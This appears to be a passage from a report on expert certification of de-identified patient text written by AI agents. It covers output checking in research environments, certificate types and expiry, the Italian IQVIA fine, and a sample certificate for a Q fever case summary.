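No particular degree or licence makes someone an expert. OCR accepts people from statistics, mathematics and other sciences. When enforcing the rule, it looks at the expert's training, professional experience and actual use of de-identification methods. To certify an agent's prose, the expert should have experience with re-identification attacks on text, since someone who has worked only with tables may not notice what "lambing calls" reveals. The rule's wording doesn't require the expert to be independent of the hospital. If an outside company removes the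 identifiers, its contract with the hospital must authorise it to do so.

OCR doesn't prescribe a procedure, but the hospital must document the methods and results and hand them over on request. The expert usually estimates how identifiable the information is to the expected recipients, advises on changes, applies them and measures again, sometimes over several rounds. OCR adds that the information's usefulness has no bearing on whether it meets the standard, so a doctor's need to know the patient's job doesn't justify a higher risk.

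For an agent's summary, the file should contain the exact text, the model and prompt versions, the details the expert counted and those left out, the population figures, and logs of every test attack. This makes the file more revealing than the summary. A published certificate that mentions removing "large-animal veterinarian" undoes the edit, so the hospital needs a full version for OCR and a shorter one for readers.

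The Privacy Rule doesn't require an expiry date, but some experts set one anyway. According to OCR, they base the period on how quickly they expect computing power and access to other data to change. After that date, an expert has to check whether further releases to the same recipient, such as monthly reports, need stronger treatment. OCR also says that data already released don't necessarily lose their protection when the certificate expires. That is a sensible legal rule, but an AI agent built after the expiry date can attack old text as easily as new text.

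### How secure research environments check outputs

Secure research environments, which are locked computer systems where approved researchers analyse confidential records, already have staff review outputs one at a time before release. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide that draws on a meeting of 20 practitioners from 15 organisations, describes the routine. A researcher submits a table or a statistical model with enough supporting information to judge it, and a checker approves or rejects it. The guide recommends that a second checker then review the output. Most environments check everything. A few check a random selection or limit how much researchers can take out, and nobody knows how well these approaches work.

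Rules-based checkers enforce limits without exceptions, such as a ban on table cells that count fewer than ten people. Under principles-based checking, a researcher can ask for an exception to such a limit by showing that the output is important and reveals nothing sensitive, and that the case is unusual.

*A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) explains that whether a zero in a table discloses anything depends on context. A zero may reveal that nobody in a region earned more than a certain amount, but a zero for cancer of an organ among people born without that organ reveals nothing. Prose has this problem throughout. The word "veterinarian" can identify the patient in one summary and be harmless in another, where it refers to whoever treated the patient's dog. Principles suit prose better than rules do, but applying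 them takes skilled people, who are scarce. The paper quotes a warning from DARE UK, a research programme, that staff shortages are holding back the growth of trusted research environments.

Their free toolkit, SACRO, automates part of the work. The researcher adds "acro" to the usual command for a table or regression, and the software tests the result as soon as it is produced. It checks, for example, whether enough people contribute to each figure and whether a few of them dominate a total. It can also round or suppress figures at the researcher's request. It marks each output as a pass, a fail or in need of review.

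A pass means only that an output has met a minimum that staff would otherwise check by hand. It doesn't certify that the output is safe. The version of the software that Preen and colleagues describe doesn't compare outputs with each other, so it would miss the subtraction that exposed one veterinarian among four Q fever patients. They explain that rules for such comparisons are often unclear and that the software has access to each result only when the researcher produces it.

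SACRO's approach also depends on sorting statistics into 14 groups with similar risks, such as frequency tables and correlation coefficients, but a paragraph about a patient fits none of them. The people with the most practice in reviewing outputs largely avoid reviewing prose. Green and colleagues advise data services to review statistics instead of full papers, partly because text takes so long to check, and they cover qualitative data only in an appendix.

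There seems to be no published figure for how often checkers approve an output that reveals someone's data. Green and colleagues report good evidence that researchers make mistakes when left to protect the data themselves, but little evidence so far about how much harm those mistakes cause. A hospital could measure how often its own checkers miss leaks by slipping invented summaries with known leaks into their queue and counting how many they approve.

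Recent guidance on AI mostly concerns the release of models. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes 28 recommendations, including test attacks before release, and assigns each to a role such as researcher or output checker. It also ranks projects by how likely an attack is and how much it could expose. UK LLC, which runs a secure environment for British research data, forbids researchers to bring AI models in or take them out, under a policy last changed in May 2026. DARE UK's *Research Exemplars* describes TransPECT, a project that will develop tests for whether a language model trained on clinical notes can safely leave a secure environment. A hospital can borrow the assigned roles and the test attacks, but it still has to decide how to check the paragraphs its agent writes.

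### Certifying outputs, processes or settings

The expert can sign a certificate for each output, for the process that produces the outputs, or for outputs that stay with recipients bound by a contract and access controls.

| What the certificate covers | Main cost | Evidence needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each output | Skilled time for every text | An estimate of k, attacks on that text, and two reviewers | Reviewers miss a clue, or several approved texts combine |
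| The process | New tests after every change | Attacks on a random sample and on the most unusual cases, with fixed versions of the model and prompt | The average hides a few exposed patients, or the process changes |
| Outputs in a controlled setting | Contracts, logins and audits | Signed terms, access logs, and proof that the hospital would notice a breach | A recipient copies the text out, or already knows the patient |

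Reviewing every output soon becomes expensive. If an agent writes 200 summaries a day and two checkers each spend 15 minutes on every one, the hospital needs 100 hours of checking a day, or about 13 full-time staff. Testing the process is far cheaper. At the prices given earlier, showing that the average risk is below 1 percent costs at most about $1,200, but the result is only weak evidence about the risk to the one veterinarian in the collection.

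HIPAA seems to leave room for certifying a process. OCR's answer about expiry dates refers to a determination about a data set "or the method that generated such a data set". OCR used this phrase in passing and was not ruling on AI agents, so an expert who relies on it should explain why the tested outputs represent the untested ones.

Controlled settings fail when people break the conditions. On May 26, 2026 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined a subsidiary of the health data company IQVIA €5 million. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) explains that the authority had allowed the subsidiary to set up two health databases, but the subsidiary hadn't respected guarantees meant to limit the risk to individuals. Lifebit, a software vendor with an interest in selling stricter controls, reports that UK Biobank disclosed in May 2026 that approved researchers had taken derived data sets out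 of its platform. HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs* advises assuming that anything released may later become public.

It makes sense for a hospital to certify each summary about one patient separately and to use a process certificate for routine text about large groups. A controlled setting can reduce the risk further, but on its own it is a weak basis for a certificate.

### When a process certificate lapses

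A test measures how often specific attackers succeed against text that a given model writes from a given set of records and instructions. If any of these changes, the result applies to a system the hospital no longer uses or to attackers it no longer faces.

In tests by Li, Wen and Li, a detailed instruction to anonymise left about twice as many people identifiable as a brief one. A small change meant to improve a prompt could therefore double a hospital's risk without the hospital noticing. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so the hospital should insist on a fixed version where it can.

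The hospital can freeze the model, the prompt and, to some extent, the records, but it cannot control the attackers, so a certificate can lapse even if the hospital changes nothing.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The model, prompt, search tools or redaction software changes | Stop releases until a new random sample passes |
| The agent gains new records, such as those of a rural clinic | Test a sample that includes the new patients |
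| The text will go to new recipients or become public | Choose the attackers and threshold again, then re-test |
| A stronger AI agent comes out, or a useful register goes online | Attack stored copies of earlier outputs as well as new ones |
| The agent reaches the number of outputs that the certificate allows | Stop releases |
| Someone names a patient, or a tester finds a leak that the process should have caught | Withdraw the certificate and look for other texts with the same fault |

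Withdrawing a certificate stops new releases but can't recall old ones. Copies may remain in recipients' inboxes and in web archives, as the Australian health department found when it took down its Medicare file. A language model may also have been trained on the text. The hospital can ask recipients to delete their copies only if it knows who they are. SATRE, a specification for secure research environments, calls for a record of what was released, when, and on whose authority, and an agent's operator needs one too.

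For public text, the certifier has to consider risk over many years, because an expiry date six months after release does not reduce that risk. If new tools and new public sources give someone an independent 1 percent chance of identifying a patient each year, the total chance after 20 years is about 18 percent.

### The Italian fine on IQVIA

An organisation that relies on a low risk score can still be fined. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined IQVIA Solutions Italy €7 million in decision no. 710 (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026*, 2026), published on October 2. The company had built a database on about one million patients of 800 family doctors and used it for studies commissioned by drug companies and others.

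Rijo (2026) reports in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* that the doctors all used the same practice management software. IQVIA paid for an add-on that extracted the patients' records and sent them on, and in return the doctors got their software subscription free.

IQVIA's claim that the data were anonymous failed. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, every patient had a code that stayed the same over time, which let someone follow a patient through the years. Combined with the patient's year of birth, sex, location, diagnoses and prescriptions, the code made it possible to single out patients and potentially identify them by reasonable means.

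IQVIA had two assessments that rated the risk as low. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that one of them, based on k, gave a final risk value of 3, which the company called low. If that value was k, a random guess would be right a third of the time, which fails even the loosest common threshold. The Garante's more basic objection was that such a calculation covers only some of the details in a record, so a patient can still stand out on the rest. The experts who approved the edX file made the same mistake. IQVIA also argued that the code was a meaningless string, but scrambling an identifier doesn't make the record behind it any less distinctive. It also didn't matter whether IQVIA intended to identify anyone, because being able to do so was enough.

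The clearest failure was in the free-text notes, where doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses. The add-on hadn't removed them, and IQVIA hadn't checked what it was extracting. The database held direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients, and health information for about 3,080 of them.

The Garante held IQVIA responsible as the *controller*, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. The database belonged to IQVIA and served its business, and IQVIA had picked the add-on and paid for the doctors' software, although it described itself as a technological, financial and operational partner in a project led by a doctors' society. Another company in the IQVIA group produced both risk assessments at IQVIA's request, which the Garante took as further evidence that IQVIA was in charge. imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026) adds that the responsibility began when the data left the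 doctors, so IQVIA couldn't present itself as a recipient who saw only coded records.

A hospital that chooses an agent, writes its prompt and commissions its certificate is in much the same position. Hiring an expert gives the hospital evidence, but the hospital remains responsible. The certificate also covers only what the agent releases. The aggregated reports IQVIA gave its customers may have been harmless, but the records behind them were still personal data.

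IQVIA has 120 days to meet the GDPR's requirements if it wants to keep using the data. Otherwise the doctors must anonymise the records themselves. Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that the company has reserved the right to appeal, so the fine may not be final.

### A model certificate for the veterinarian's summary

Suppose the hospital wants to add the summary to a library of unusual cases from across the state that physicians elsewhere can read. The library doesn't show which hospital sent a case. The hospital's name would point to one county and raise the estimated risk from 0.0013 to 0.13, above the 0.09 threshold, so the readers' copy of the certificate can't carry the hospital's letterhead.

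The certificate assumes a restricted readership. On a public website, the same sentence would reach clients who know why the veterinarian cancelled her appointments, and for them the risk is about 0.70. The figures and test results below are invented, and the 5 percent limit comes from the formula for the case where every attack fails.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Text | Case 0417, in exactly these words: "A woman in her forties who works with animals was treated for Q fever in [state] in 2026." Any change voids this certificate. |
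| Recipients | Physicians outside the state who read the library through personal logins and have agreed not to copy the text or try to identify anyone. |
| Attackers | A recipient with web search and AI agents who doesn't know the patient, the hospital, or who in the state had Q fever. |
| Method | We estimated how many people fit, using census and employment figures. On December 1–3, 2026 we ran one open-weight model without search and two agents with web search 59 times each. The file lists their versions. |
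| Result | About 750 people fit, so a random guess has a 0.13 percent chance of being right. If a reader tries only livestock workers, whom we assume to be a fifth of the group, the chance is 0.7 percent. The text meets our minimum k of 11 in both cases. No run named the patient. For each system, we are 95 percent confident that another run would name her less than 5 percent of the time. Four runs named someone else, none with high confidence. |
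| Exclusions | Relatives, clients, neighbours and anyone else who knows who had Q fever, for whom the risk is about 70 percent. The library's operator, which knows the hospital and must treat the text as protected health information. AI systems that we didn't test. Anything a reader could learn by combining this text with another about the same patient. |
| Conditions | The hospital sends the library nothing else about this patient and keeps the agent's search queries and working notes inside its own systems. |
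| Expiry | June 5, 2027. The certificate ends earlier if the case appears in the news or on social media, the library reveals the hospital, a re-test with a newer agent names the patient, or someone credibly claims to know who she is. The library then removes the text, but copies may remain. |
| Signature | Expert's name, qualifications and signature, December 5, 2026, in the hospital's copy. The readers' copy carries a reference number. |
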